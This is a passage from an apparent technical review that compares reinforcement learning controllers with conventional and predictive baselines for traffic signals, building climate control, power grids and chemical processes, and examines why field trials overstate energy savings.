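*LightSim* also tested a shared DQN controller on 16 junctions. Its average queue score was 233, compared with 1,238 for the fixed plan and 1,410 for max pressure. In a separate test, the researchers trained a different kind of model to imitate max pressure and a green wave, which is a fixed plan timed so that groups of cars can pass several junctions without stopping. The model beat both, with queues 26% shorter than those of the green wave, the best of five conventional baselines. This comparison is stronger than the first, but neither test included the version of max pressure that accounts for switching losses, which was the best conventional controller in the paper's other tests on the same grid.

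The best conventional baseline also varies from city to city. *LightSim* compared five conventional controllers on street networks from six cities. Max pressure let the most vehicles through in Manhattan, London, Mumbai and Sioux Falls, while the green wave was best in Shanghai and a self-organising rule was best in San Francisco. The best controller in each city beat the second best by at most about 2%. The comparison included no learned controllers, so it is unknown whether they would have beaten the best conventional controller in each city.

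Several max pressure designs now coordinate junctions explicitly and would be stronger baselines than the version in the Lisbon test. Al Asif and colleagues describe one that gives extra weight to fast-moving traffic, so an approaching group of cars can get a green before it has to stop. In simulation, this version had less delay than SCATS and four other max pressure variants. Another study simulated a real network of 33 junctions. Using max pressure at every junction cut total travel time by 8.2%, but using it at eight carefully chosen junctions, with fixed plans at the rest, cut it by 10.4%. A mix of max pressure and fixed plans may therefore be a stronger baseline than max pressure at every junction.

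### Learned controllers that build on conventional rules

Some of the better learned controllers owe part of their performance to the methods they compete with. During training, GuidedLight, the controller Korecki used, explores by trying the actions that a self-organising rule would choose, rather than random ones. It also measures how full each lane is instead of counting vehicles, since five cars are a bigger problem on a 25-metre lane than on a 50-metre one. Korecki trained it on a regular grid, tested it without further training on irregular networks, and reports shorter travel times than with either the conventional or the other learned methods.

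Learning can also adjust the settings of a conventional rule. In one example from Al Asif and colleagues' review, researchers wrote a max pressure rule with a threshold for changing phase, which reduced total delay by about 10% compared with an earlier variant. When they used PPO to choose the rule's parameters, the reduction rose to about 44%, so delay was about 38% lower than with the original parameters. That is a large gain over an advanced conventional design, but it may come from better tuning rather than from RL specifically. An ordinary search over the same parameters would show whether RL was necessary.

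Better measurements can also help both conventional and learned controllers. A 2021 method called Efficient Pressure simplified the calculation of pressure for both, and a 2022 method extended it to count moving vehicles as well as queues. A fair test would therefore let the max pressure baseline use the same calculation as the learned controller.

A controller that combines the two approaches may lose the guarantees of the conventional one. Al Asif and colleagues point out that a learned controller with pressure as its reward can still choose a phase that max pressure would not, and Varaiya's proof then no longer applies. An owner who values that guarantee might prefer a conventional rule with learned settings, if someone has proved that the settings preserve it.

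### Detectors, saturation and the simulator

The learned controllers' largest wins over competent conventional control came in tests where they had more information than the conventional controllers. They had this advantage in the comparison with MOVA and probably in the 2026 comparison with actuated control. In *LightSim*, both sides had direct measurements of the traffic, and the lead over well-set max pressure was smaller. In Lisbon, the learned controller lost to max pressure at the single junction. These tests are too few to prove that sensors explain the pattern, and they also differ in traffic, junction layout and tuning, but they make it risky to credit the whole gain to learning.

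With demand at 130% of capacity in *LightSim*, DQN kept shorter queues than the fixed plan but let through fewer vehicles (5,769 versus 6,070). A city trying to clear a jam might therefore prefer the fixed plan.

Max pressure can also fail on crowded roads. Al Asif and colleagues describe a case from their simulation in which cars turning left want to enter a lane of the next road that is already full. The other lanes are nearly empty, so the road looks open on average. The controller gives the turning cars a green light that they cannot use, and the first car blocks everyone behind it. Measuring the lane that drivers want would reduce the problem, so a baseline that uses only averages is weaker than it needs to be in such traffic.

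The simulator can affect the result even when the road network looks the same. *LightSim* treats traffic as a flow instead of tracking individual cars. On the grid of 16 junctions, PPO ranked ahead of DQN in *LightSim*, but DQN ranked first in SUMO. The two set-ups gave the controllers different measurements and rewards, which may have caused the reversal. Absolute delays also differed widely. At the single junction, the fixed plan's average delay was 0.67 seconds in *LightSim* and 8.13 seconds in SUMO.

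In one test of transfer between the simulators, researchers trained a DQN controller in *LightSim*, recorded its timing pattern and replayed it in SUMO. Average delay fell 80%, from 135.9 seconds under the fixed plan to 27.5. This is less impressive than it looks, because the recorded pattern was itself essentially a fixed plan, with about 20 seconds of green for one direction and 17.5 for the other. The old plan gave both directions 30 seconds, although one had 50% more traffic. An engineer using Webster's formula might have achieved much of the same reduction.

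### The test that is still missing

These experiments support the limited claim that a learned controller trained on varied traffic can reduce delay by roughly a tenth to a third, compared with well-timed actuated control, at a single junction with good vehicle counts and moderate to heavy traffic. Its advantage over a well-set max pressure controller is smaller and less certain. On networks, the outcome depends on the street layout and on how well each controller coordinates neighbouring junctions.

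None of these experiments compared a learned controller with SCOOT or SCATS on a network, or with a MOVA installation tuned by an experienced engineer. Some of the conventional controllers, such as Surtrac and the self-organising one, predicted arrivals over a short period, but none used model predictive control with a longer horizon. The experiments also left out detector faults, which the paper on the 2026 actuated test lists as future work.

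The most informative next test would use an irregular city network, such as one from RESCO, and simulate whole days with quiet nights, rush hours and blocked roads. It would compare the learned controller with a commercial adaptive system, a coordinated version of max pressure and a predictive controller, each tuned with as much computing time as the learned controller gets for training. Every controller would run once with ordinary loop detectors and once with cameras. If the learned controller still had the least delay with loops alone, a city could expect some benefit from learning without buying new sensors.

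## Simulation tests against predictive control in buildings, grids and process plants

The traffic experiments did not compare learned controllers with long-horizon model predictive control (MPC). Researchers have made that comparison mainly in buildings, where heat moves slowly enough for a day-long plan to be useful. The learned controllers nearly always beat simple rules, but they usually performed as well as MPC or somewhat worse. Tests on power grids and chemical processes gave similar results, although they seldom include the controllers that real operators would install.

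### Predictive control in an auditorium and a house

In *Energy-Efficient Control of a Building HVAC System using Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Devraj and colleagues simulated the air conditioning of a 465-square-metre auditorium at the University of Florida. Each controller set the air flow, the share of outdoor air and two air temperatures. The rule-based baseline was a widely used design that always cools the air to about 13 degrees and reheats it when the room needs less cooling. The model predictive controller planned 24 hours ahead in five-minute steps. The learned controller trained on weather from the summer of 2016, and the energy comparison used one hot, humid day in July 2017. Occupancy varied between tests, but none of the controllers could measure it.

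| People present, as a share of capacity | RL's saving over the rules | MPC's saving over the rules | RL's energy use compared with MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 13% | 9% higher |
| 75% | 9% | 16% | 8% higher |
| 50% | 15% | 21% | 8% higher |
| 25% | 20% | 26% | 8% higher |

The reinforcement learning (RL) controller's energy saving over the rule-based controller was four times as large in a quarter-full room as in a full one, but its performance relative to model predictive control (MPC) hardly changed. The saving grew because, with fewer people giving off heat, the rule-based controller more often cooled the air and then reheated it, which wasted energy that any better controller could save. RL used more energy than MPC in every test, but a paper that compared it only with the rule-based controller in the quarter-full room would have reported a 20% saving.

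Part of MPC's lead may come from better information, since it received the exact outdoor weather for the next 24 hours while the learned controller received only the current outdoor temperature and humidity. However, MPC used a simplified model that left out the temperature of the walls. Raman and colleagues also replaced the rule-based controller from an earlier version of the study with a more efficient one, which made the baseline harder to beat. In separate tests in cooler seasons, the learned controller kept the room comfortable until the outdoor air was colder and drier than anything in its training.

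Kurte, Amasyali and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Model-Free and Model-Based HVAC Control for Residential Demand Response*, compared RL and MPC in a simulated two-zone house in Knoxville, Tennessee, where electricity cost 25 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2 and 7 in the afternoon and 5 cents at other times. Both controllers received the same forecasts of prices and outdoor temperatures for the next six hours, and both had to choose thermostat settings between 21 and 23 degrees. MPC also used the simulator itself as its model.

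Over a simulated July, cooling cost $37.33 with reinforcement learning (RL), 16% more than the $32.27 it cost with model predictive control (MPC). Compared with a thermostat fixed at the warmest permitted setting, RL saved 19% and MPC saved 30%. Most of the difference between RL and MPC arose when electricity was expensive. In those hours, RL used 102 kilowatt-hours and MPC used 82. The fixed thermostat was a very weak baseline because it could not cool the house before prices rose. A timer that lowered the setting at noon would have cost almost nothing and shown how much of RL's 19% saving required learning.

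### BOPTEST and its supplied baseline

Every research group that writes its own simulation also has to write its own baseline. BOPTEST, the Building Optimization Testing Framework, provides shared versions of both. It contains detailed physical models of several buildings, with weather data, standard test periods and a baseline controller. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), a paper on learned heating control, calls it a standard way to evaluate such controllers. Researchers connect their own controller to a modelled building, and the framework calculates the same measures for everyone, including energy, cost, emissions, computing time and discomfort. Discomfort is measured in kelvin-hours, so a room that is 2 degrees too cold for 3 hours adds 6 kelvin-hours.

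Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, used BOPTEST to test soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm suited to continuous settings such as temperatures. The test covered the two coldest weeks of the winter in a Belgian house with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The reward gave more weight to comfort in cold weather and to energy in mild weather. They compared the controller with two earlier RL controllers, an MPC controller designed for this house, and BOPTEST's supplied controller, which they describe as optimised.

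The new controller used the least energy and caused the least discomfort of the five. The supplied controller did worst on both measures, and MPC came very close to the new controller. This range of baselines is much better than usual, and the learned controller did well to match MPC without forecasts. But the MPC controller was fairly simple. Its model used a single temperature for the whole house, so it could not distinguish heat stored in the floor from heat in the air. The two RL baselines were trained to reduce running costs and discomfort, whereas the study ranked all five controllers by energy use and discomfort. The study also tested the new controller in a simulated office near Denver, but did not test any of the other four there.

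Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, built a stronger MPC controller for the same Belgian house. Its model tracked five temperatures, including those of the floor and walls, and it planned 24 hours ahead with exact forecasts. Their learned controllers used SAC and DDPG, another algorithm for continuous settings. The researchers tuned these controllers with 128 trials per algorithm at each comfort penalty they tested.

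The comfort penalty is the weight on each kelvin-hour of discomfort in the controller's objective. The researchers gave RL and MPC the same range of penalties, which let them separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the objective. The table shows averages over three two-week test periods.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (K·h) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied PI controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
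| MPC, penalty of 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, penalty of 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, penalty of 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, strict comfort | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, strict comfort | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, strict comfort | 2.76 | 12.7 |

With a penalty of 2, SAC used 16% less energy than the supplied controller. It also used 2% less than MPC, but with twice the discomfort. Reporting only energy use could therefore have made SAC look slightly better than MPC.

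In the strict versions, the algorithms treated the comfort limits as rules that the controller should never break. Some test periods began with the house outside the limits, so the heat pump could not always satisfy them, and in practice the rules became a very large penalty for discomfort. SAC then used 12% more energy than the supplied controller and 22% more than strict MPC, and kept the house less comfortable than strict MPC did. The same learning algorithm can therefore appear to save 16% or use 12% more, depending on how its designers treat comfort. The researchers otherwise found only small differences between the algorithms, and they conclude that the treatment of comfort affects energy use more than the choice between RL and MPC.

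The controller supplied with BOPTEST is a weak baseline because it receives no forecast of when the comfort limits will change. About half of the discomfort it allowed occurred in the two hours after a change. On weekdays the tighter limits began at around eight in the evening, when the family came home, and the controller had not started heating beforehand. An ordinary heating timer avoids this problem by starting early. BOPTEST makes it easy to compare papers, but any paper that uses the supplied controller as its only baseline has this weakness.

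### A fortnight in which RL beat good predictive control

Liebeskind and colleagues compared controllers that trade energy against comfort by plotting both measures for every penalty. They counted a result as beaten if the rival method could provide at least as much comfort with no more energy. In the two cold test fortnights, MPC beat 9 of SAC's 16 results, while SAC beat 1 of MPC's 16. In the mildest fortnight, SAC beat 6 of MPC's 8.

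This is a convincing win for RL, since MPC had the same objective, exact forecasts and more information about the house. The learned controllers did not receive MPC's forecast of the heat from people and appliances or its estimates of the floor and wall temperatures.

The difference between the controllers' models probably explains the result. The learned controllers trained on a copy of the BOPTEST simulator that matched the original to within about 0.05 degrees. MPC used a simplified model with a typical error of 0.25 degrees on data it had not been fitted to, so RL could learn details of the house that MPC's model left out. A real house has no copy this accurate, so this advantage may shrink outside the simulation.

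The other likely cause is that MPC's plan stops at 24 hours and, as in the earlier cold-store example, gives no value to heat that remains in the floor after that. Liebeskind and colleagues note that this limits how far ahead MPC can trade energy against comfort. At low comfort penalties, the learned controllers began heating while MPC left the heat pump off. The theory linking the two methods suggests adding a value for stored heat, which would show whether the 24-hour horizon was the cause.

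Other comparisons have also favoured RL when MPC's model or forecasts were poor. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ceusters and colleagues of sites that manage several forms of energy together. With realistic, imperfect predictions, RL outperformed an MPC controller limited to a linear model. In another study they cite, which covered a simulated year, SAC saved 7.1% of a building's energy and three kinds of MPC saved between 7.2% and 8.4%. That difference would barely affect the energy bill, so an owner might reasonably choose whichever controller was easier to maintain.

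### A building benchmark with only a schedule

*Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* (Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned controllers, SAC and DDPG, with the baseline schedule of a simulated commercial building, but not with a predictive controller. The learned controllers trained on a fortnight in July. In that fortnight, the schedule scored −167.5, SAC −119.2 and DDPG −115.2, where a score closer to zero is better. Both learned controllers also beat the schedule in four later fortnights, from August to November.

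They then simplified the DDPG controller so building operators could understand and trust it more easily. They recorded its settings during each two-week test, averaged them over blocks of 2, 4 or 8 hours, and replayed the averages as a fixed schedule. Performance hardly fell, because a large building warms and cools too slowly to respond to rapid changes in the settings.

As a check, Goldfeder and colleagues also averaged the settings over a whole week. The resulting controller kept its settings fixed all week and still beat the baseline schedule. They conclude that the baseline was significantly inefficient and that better simple schedules should be achievable.

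The researchers tested the averages on the same fortnights they came from, so the weekly settings suited the weather better than an operator's guess in advance would have. The check is still an easy way to detect a weak baseline. If constant settings beat the existing schedule, much of the learned controller's gain comes from choosing better average settings, which an engineer could do by trial and error.

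### Greedy search and expert rules in power grids

Most of the comparable experiments on power grids concern topology control. A substation joins its power lines on two conductors called busbars, and operators can move a line from one busbar to the other. This redirects current away from an overloaded line without changing the output of any power station. Choosing an action is hard because there are so many options. A substation with ten connections has up to 512 arrangements, and one benchmark grid with 36 substations has nearly 67,000 possible single actions.

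Learning to Run a Power Network is a series of contests in which controllers have to keep a simulated grid running. If a line stays overloaded, it disconnects, its current shifts to other lines, and a blackout may follow. The simplest baseline does nothing. A baseline built on expert rules leaves the grid alone while it is safe, reconnects lines when possible, and restores the normal layout after a disturbance. Greedy search simulates each permitted action one step ahead and picks the one that results in the lowest maximum line load.

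Better rules can remove RL's apparent advantage. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, started from a successful contest entry that had both a rule-based and an RL version. They changed the controller to prefer actions that would keep the grid stable even if one more line failed, and to return to the original layout afterwards. These changes improved the rule-based version by 27%, bringing it to about the level of the RL version. An RL controller at that level would have appeared about 27% better than the old rules but barely better than the new ones. The same ideas helped the learned version less, raising its score from 46.89 to 49.12, or about 5%, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the contests by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025).

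Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tested a newer method on three grids. When a line approaches its limit, a neural network predicts how risky the grid would be after each possible action. The controller keeps the actions with the lowest predicted risk, up to 512 on the larger grids, and a policy trained with PPO chooses among them. The tests covered five simulated weeks per grid, in five-minute steps. The table shows average rewards, which increase the longer the grid survives.

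| Grid | Plain PPO | New RL method | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 106,856 | 127,823 | 127,823 (greedy search) |
| 36 substations | 120,541 | 149,963 | 158,549 (greedy search) |
| 118 substations | 23,831 | 84,644 | 137,421 (LJN, a contest winner) |

On the smallest grid, the new method and greedy search both survived every week, so the test was too easy to separate them. On the middle grid, the new method did 24% better than plain PPO but 5% worse than greedy search. On the largest, it did 255% better than plain PPO, the figure reported in the abstract, but 38% worse than LJN.

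On the two smaller grids, greedy search and the new method chose from the same list of actions, and neither had a time limit. The new method was about 200 times faster on the 36-substation grid, averaging 0.9 milliseconds per step compared with 184 for greedy search. But the grid needs a decision only every five minutes, so greedy search could have taken over a thousand times longer and still finished in time. Speed would matter more on a much larger grid, or if operators wanted to check each action against hundreds of possible failures.

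On the largest grid, the contest rules allowed actions at up to three substations and three lines in each step, but Dogoulis and Cordy limited their method to one action, which they say explains part of its deficit. LJN is also a poor stand-in for conventional control. Van der Sar and colleagues list its full version as a combination of PPO and mathematical optimisation, although Dogoulis and Cordy describe it as a highly specialised engineering solution. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the new method compares with conventional control on a grid of that size. All these controllers are also far from practical use there, since even LJN kept the grid running for only about two and a half days of the week on average.

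RL has also beaten a serious search-based rival in this field. In the 2022 contest, an entry modelled on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, finished ahead of two greedy searches, one of which also used an optimiser. All three entries could simulate actions before taking them. AlphaZero's method looks several moves ahead and uses what it has learned to choose which sequences to explore. This helps in a grid because a safe layout may take several actions to reach, and greedy search may reject the first one if it brings no immediate benefit. The ranking does not show the margin of the win, and part of the advantage came from looking further ahead rather than from learning.

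These experiments leave out optimal power flow, the standard calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the limits of the power lines. An operator deciding whether to install a learned controller would want to know whether it still helps once that calculation has been run.

### Chemical processes and controllers with perfect foresight

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of simulated chemical processes and compares three RL algorithms with nonlinear MPC, which does not simplify the model into straight-line relationships. One process is a stirred tank in which a controller adjusts the cooling water to hold a chemical at its target concentration. The others are a column that transfers a substance between a liquid and a gas, a reactor that grows crystals, and four connected water tanks.

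Bloor and colleagues' MPC controller, which they call an oracle, had a perfect model, exact knowledge of the current state and advance knowledge of every disturbance within its horizon. The table shows how far each learned controller's median score fell short of the oracle's, on a normalised scale where zero means equal performance.

| Process | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred tank | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
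| Extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystal reactor | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four water tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

The best learned controllers almost matched the oracle on the first two processes but fell well short of it on the others. This time the learned controllers may have been the poorly tuned ones, since each algorithm trained for 50,000 steps with its software's default settings and a single random seed, whereas Liebeskind and colleagues searched for good settings and then trained for 1.2 million steps. Bloor and colleagues considered their training runs long for these processes, but more tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

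The learned controllers also differed when the temperature of the liquid entering the stirred tank jumped partway through a test. SAC came closer to the oracle than DDPG did when the jump was within the range used in training. When the jump was slightly larger than any in training, SAC overreacted and DDPG did better. In a second test, the tank's temperature had to stay within limits. DDPG's estimated probability of breaking them was 7.3% with the ordinary reward and 0.03% with an added penalty for violations, while the oracle never broke them. The manager of a real plant would probably care more about the probability of a violation than about a small difference in the average score.

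An oracle like this estimates an upper bound on how much any controller could still improve. If a learned controller is within 0.002 of the oracle, further research can improve little on that task. A large gap is harder to interpret, since some of it may be impossible to close without knowing the future.

A learned controller might lose to the oracle and still beat every controller that a plant could install, because real MPC has an approximate model, noisy measurements and imperfect forecasts. The comparisons in PC-Gym also lack a tuned PID controller, which many plants would use for a single tank, so they cannot show whether RL would improve on current practice.

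The bound's accuracy also depends on how researchers calculate it. Bloor and colleagues' oracle planned only two steps ahead for the crystal reactor, so it may have missed better long-term plans. A controller can also appear to beat a true optimum if its limits are slightly looser. This happened in *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*, where Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026) simulated a week of cooling in a house in Indiana. With a constant electricity price, an omniscient controller, with exact knowledge of the house and the future, saved $1.00 compared with a fixed thermostat. Two much simpler controllers saved $1.15 because they let the house become slightly too warm for short periods, while the omniscient controller never broke the comfort limits.

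### Model cost, forecasts and computing time

*Counter-Dyna* lists the effort of building a model among MPC's drawbacks, and researchers could give it as a reason to leave MPC out of a comparison. The objection is fair for many sites, but the learned controllers in these tests also needed a model, since they trained in simulators that someone had to build. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted their MPC model to two simulated weeks of ordinary heating data in about 16 seconds on one processor core, not counting the work of designing the model. Each learned controller needed about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor and the equivalent of 34 years of simulated operation, far more than it could get in the real house.

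Predictive control can also be much simpler than the versions in most papers. Dierking and colleagues start from a rough description of a house, in which the next temperature is

*T*(next) = *a* × *T*(now) + (1 − *a*) × *R* × (*q* + *w*)

Here *q* is the heat that the equipment adds or removes, *w* represents the effects of weather, sunshine and people, *R* describes the insulation, and *a* is the share of a temperature change that remains after one step. In the total cost of *q* over a day, *R* scales the whole sum and *w* adds a fixed amount. Neither changes which temperatures are cheapest, so the controller does not need their values.

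The controller needs the electricity prices, the comfort limits, a limit on how fast the temperature can change, and *a*. Calculated from the average for more than 2,000 homes, *a* is about 0.89 for a one-hour step. If the price rises from 14.3 to 21.4 cents at five in the afternoon, making the house a little cooler just before five costs 14.3 units. About 0.89 of that cooling carries over, which saves 0.89 × 21.4, or about 19 units, in the next hour. At a constant price of 14.3 cents it would save less than 13 units, so the controller lets the house stay warm.

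With prices that varied over the day, the week's cooling cost $21.00 with the fixed thermostat, $18.96 with this simple predictive controller and $18.65 with the omniscient controller. The simple controller therefore achieved 87% of the omniscient controller's saving. A learned controller under the same comfort limits could save at most 11% compared with the thermostat, and less than 2% compared with the simple controller. The result comes from one simulated summer week, but it weakens the case for using a fixed thermostat as the only baseline when a detailed model is too expensive.

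The use of perfect forecasts is a more serious objection, because no real controller has them. Raman and colleagues and Liebeskind and colleagues both gave MPC exact weather forecasts and gave their learned controllers less information about the future. MPC's advantage in these tests could shrink or disappear with real forecasts, as it did in the study by Ceusters and colleagues. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues tested both methods in an occupied house in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), and the savings were too close to tell which method saved more.

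Researchers can fix this by giving both controllers the same realistic forecasts, such as archived weather predictions, and reporting the perfect-forecast version separately as a bound. The objection is also weaker where the useful forecast is a published electricity tariff or an occupancy schedule. Dierking and colleagues' simple controller uses no forecasts other than these.

The objection that MPC computes too slowly is the easiest to check, because researchers only have to compare its computing time with the time between decisions. Raman and colleagues' MPC took about 3 seconds for a decision due every five minutes. Liebeskind and colleagues' took about 4 seconds, and at most 6.3, for a decision due every fifteen minutes. The MPC plans in the Knoxville study would also have been ready in time. The controller made a new plan once an hour, and each took around 14 minutes on a desktop computer,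 although computing a whole month of operation took about seven days.

The learned controllers were far faster. Liebeskind and colleagues' controller took 22 millionths of a second per decision, fast enough for a building to run it on a very cheap processor. That is a real benefit, but it should be reported separately from energy savings. If an MPC solver cannot finish in time, a fair test stops it at the deadline and uses the best plan it has found, as Liebeskind and colleagues did, rather than replacing MPC with a thermostat.

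The table below compares each learned controller with a weak and a strong baseline. For the chemical processes, the strong baseline is a bound that no real controller could be expected to reach.

| Study | System | Strongest baseline | Result against the weak baseline | Result against the strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues | Auditorium cooling | MPC with exact weather forecasts | 5–20% less energy than rules | 8–9% more energy |
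| Kurte and colleagues | House cooling | MPC with the simulator as its model | 19% lower cost than a fixed thermostat | 16% higher cost |
| Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues | House heating | MPC with a one-temperature model | Less energy and discomfort than the supplied controller | About equal |
| Liebeskind and colleagues (SAC, penalty of 2) | The same house | MPC with a five-temperature model and exact forecasts | 16% less energy and 78% less discomfort than the supplied controller | 2% less energy, but twice the discomfort |
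| Goldfeder and colleagues | Commercial building | None beyond the baseline schedule | 29–31% better score on the training fortnight | Not tested |
| Lehna and colleagues | Power grid | Improved expert rules | About 27% better than the old rules (inferred) | About equal |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | Grid with 36 substations | Greedy search | 24% more reward than plain PPO | 5% less reward |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | Grid with 118 substations | LJN, itself partly learned | 255% more reward than plain PPO | 38% less reward, with fewer actions allowed |
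| Bloor and colleagues (best of three algorithms) | Four chemical processes | MPC with perfect foresight | Not tested | 0.002 to 0.579 below the bound |

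## Field trials and how their baselines were measured

In a field trial, a new controller runs a real building or plant, where forecasts are imperfect and equipment fails. Researchers can use the installed controller as the baseline instead of inventing one. But the two controllers cannot run the same building at the same time, so researchers have to estimate how much energy the old one would have used over the same period. Many of the errors in field trials come from that estimate.

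The largest body of evidence concerns heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Khabbazi and colleagues looked for every peer-reviewed field trial of model predictive control (MPC) or reinforcement learning (RL) in buildings. They found 104 papers, about 4% of the literature on the two methods. The papers describe 206 tests, 52 in homes and 154 in commercial buildings.

Khabbazi and colleagues concluded that 71% of the papers used protocols that may give unreliable estimates. In the remaining 29%, the new controllers cut energy costs by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. These averages give longer tests more weight. If a five-day test found a 40% saving and a 95-day test found 10%, the weighted average would be 11.5%, compared with a simple average of 25%.

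Both figures pool MPC and RL, but the review counts only 23 of the 206 tests as RL. In homes, all the RL tests lasted five days or less, too short for the review's criteria. None of the three RL trials that aimed to reduce costs in commercial buildings meets the criteria either. One used a simulated baseline, one had no field baseline, and one controlled a single office room for a week. The 16% and the 13% therefore appear to come entirely from MPC.

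This makes the averages more useful as a guide to baselines than as evidence for RL. If a learned controller saves 13% compared with an ordinary installed controller, MPC might have saved about as much. The commercial figure also rests on only seven whole-building tests that reported a cost saving against a measured baseline.

### Four ways to overstate a saving

In 54 of the tests, researchers measured the new controller's energy use in the real building but simulated the old controller's. Suppose the old controller would have used 100 kilowatt-hours and the new one uses 90, a saving of 10%. A simulation that is 10% too high would put the old controller's use at 110 and the saving at 18%, while one that is 10% too low would show no saving. Khabbazi and colleagues point out that building models often have errors as large as the 10–20% that advanced control typically saves. Researchers also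 tune these models by hand, and may unconsciously make the old controller look wasteful. Average savings were higher against simulated baselines than against measured ones in both homes and commercial buildings, though there were too few tests for a statistical comparison.

Measuring both controllers avoids the simulation, but researchers usually have to run them at different times, when the weather differs and the number of people in the building may too. A common remedy is to divide energy use by heating degree-days, which add up how far each day's average temperature falls below a chosen base. For example, a building might use 600 kilowatt-hours in a month with 400 degree-days under its old controller, and 450 in a month with 360 under a new one. Energy use falls by 25%, but energy use per degree-day falls by only 17%, from 1.5 to 1.25 kilowatt-hours.

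Degree-days do not account for sunshine or for a week when half the staff are away. Two identical buildings side by side would solve the problem, but such sites are extremely rare. Khabbazi and colleagues did not exclude papers for unmatched weather, so even the 29% they consider reliable may contain errors from it. Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval for their savings.

Short tests can overstate how much energy a new controller saves, because walls, floors and furniture store a lot of heat. When the new controller lets a building cool slightly, they release some of that heat into the rooms. The new controller uses less energy while this lasts, and the old one has to replace the heat after the test. Suppose a building normally uses 100 kilowatt-hours a day, the new controller's actual saving is 10%, and the building releases 50 kilowatt-hours of stored heat during the test. The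 measured saving would be about 27% over three days but about 12% over thirty.

Of the 198 tests whose length is known, 82 lasted less than a week. In homes, the average cost saving was 57% in tests shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. The results of short tests also vary more by chance, and the short tests took place in different buildings from the longer ones, so stored heat may not explain the whole difference.

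The fourth fault is controlling only part of a building, as researchers did in 110 of the 154 commercial tests. These tests reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% when the new controller ran the whole building (p = 0.004). Khabbazi and colleagues attribute the difference to uncounted heat that enters the controlled rooms from neighbouring ones.

Khabbazi and colleagues therefore kept only tests that had a measured baseline, controlled a whole building or a large part of one, and lasted at least seven days. This left 69 of the 206 tests, and they excluded another 16 for incomplete reporting. The remaining 53 tests come from 30 papers. The 71% includes papers that omitted details and some that were excluded because the test took place in a small laboratory chamber, so it is not a count of wrong results.

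### Heat from uncontrolled rooms

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) calculates how large the error from partial control can be. Suppose a controller lowers the temperature of one meeting room in a heated office building. The room needs less heating, partly because it loses less heat to the outdoors and partly because heat flows in from the offices around it. Only the lower loss to the outdoors is a real saving, because the offices' radiators have to replace the heat that flows into the meeting room.

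When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error depends only on the walls:

overestimate ÷ true saving = *α*(inside) ÷ *α*(outside)

Here *α*(inside) is the heat that flows between the room and its neighbours for each degree of temperature difference, and *α*(outside) is the same quantity for the room and the outdoors. In a square corner room with two inside walls and two outside walls, where the outside walls insulate twice as well as the inside ones, the ratio of *α*(inside) to *α*(outside) is 2, so only 10 kilowatt-hours of a reported 30 kilowatt-hour saving are real. If a room has no outside walls, none of the reported saving is real.

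In a simulation of a building in Indiana during five very cold days, a new controller ran one corner, a quarter of the floor area. It cut that corner's heating cost from $10.17 to $8.34, a saving of $1.83, or 18%. But the cost of heating the other three quarters rose from $30.49 to $31.70, so the whole building saved only $0.62.

In *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) then simulated a two-storey house from December to February. An MPC controller ran the heating on the ground floor, while the upper floor stayed at a fixed temperature. They tested two kinds of heating, each with a flat electricity price and with one that changed over the day.

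| Heating and electricity price | Apparent saving downstairs | Extra cost upstairs | True saving | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump, varying price | $103 | $41 | $62 | 65% |
| Heat pump, flat price | $83 | $54 | $29 | 185% |
| Electric resistance, varying price | $281 | $118 | $163 | 72% |
| Electric resistance, flat price | $230 | $151 | $79 | 190% |

The error was much smaller with varying prices because the controller then saved money in a second way. It heated the ground floor while electricity was cheap and let it cool when the price rose. This saving does not depend on keeping the room colder than its neighbours. If *r* is the saving from shifting heat to cheaper hours divided by the true saving from lower temperatures, the relative error becomes

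overestimate ÷ true saving = [*α*(inside) ÷ *α*(outside)] ÷ (1 + *r*)

In this house, the ratio of the two *α* values is 1.905. With the heat pump and varying prices, *r* was 1.92, which gives 1.905 ÷ 2.92, or 0.65. With electric resistance heating and a flat price, *r* was zero, which gives the full 1.905.

The formulas apply to any controller, so an RL trial in a few rooms has the same bias. Researchers can also use the theory to correct a reported saving if they have temperature records and good estimates of the heat flow through the walls. In the review, 46 papers tested control of only part of a commercial building, and none of them made this correction.

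Both 2026 papers rely on simulations in which heat flow is linear. The simulated house had no air moving between floors, and its controller knew the future weather exactly. The error in a real building would therefore be somewhat different. The theory also doesn't cover savings in peak demand, which are not proportional to the heat supplied.

### RL and predictive control in one house

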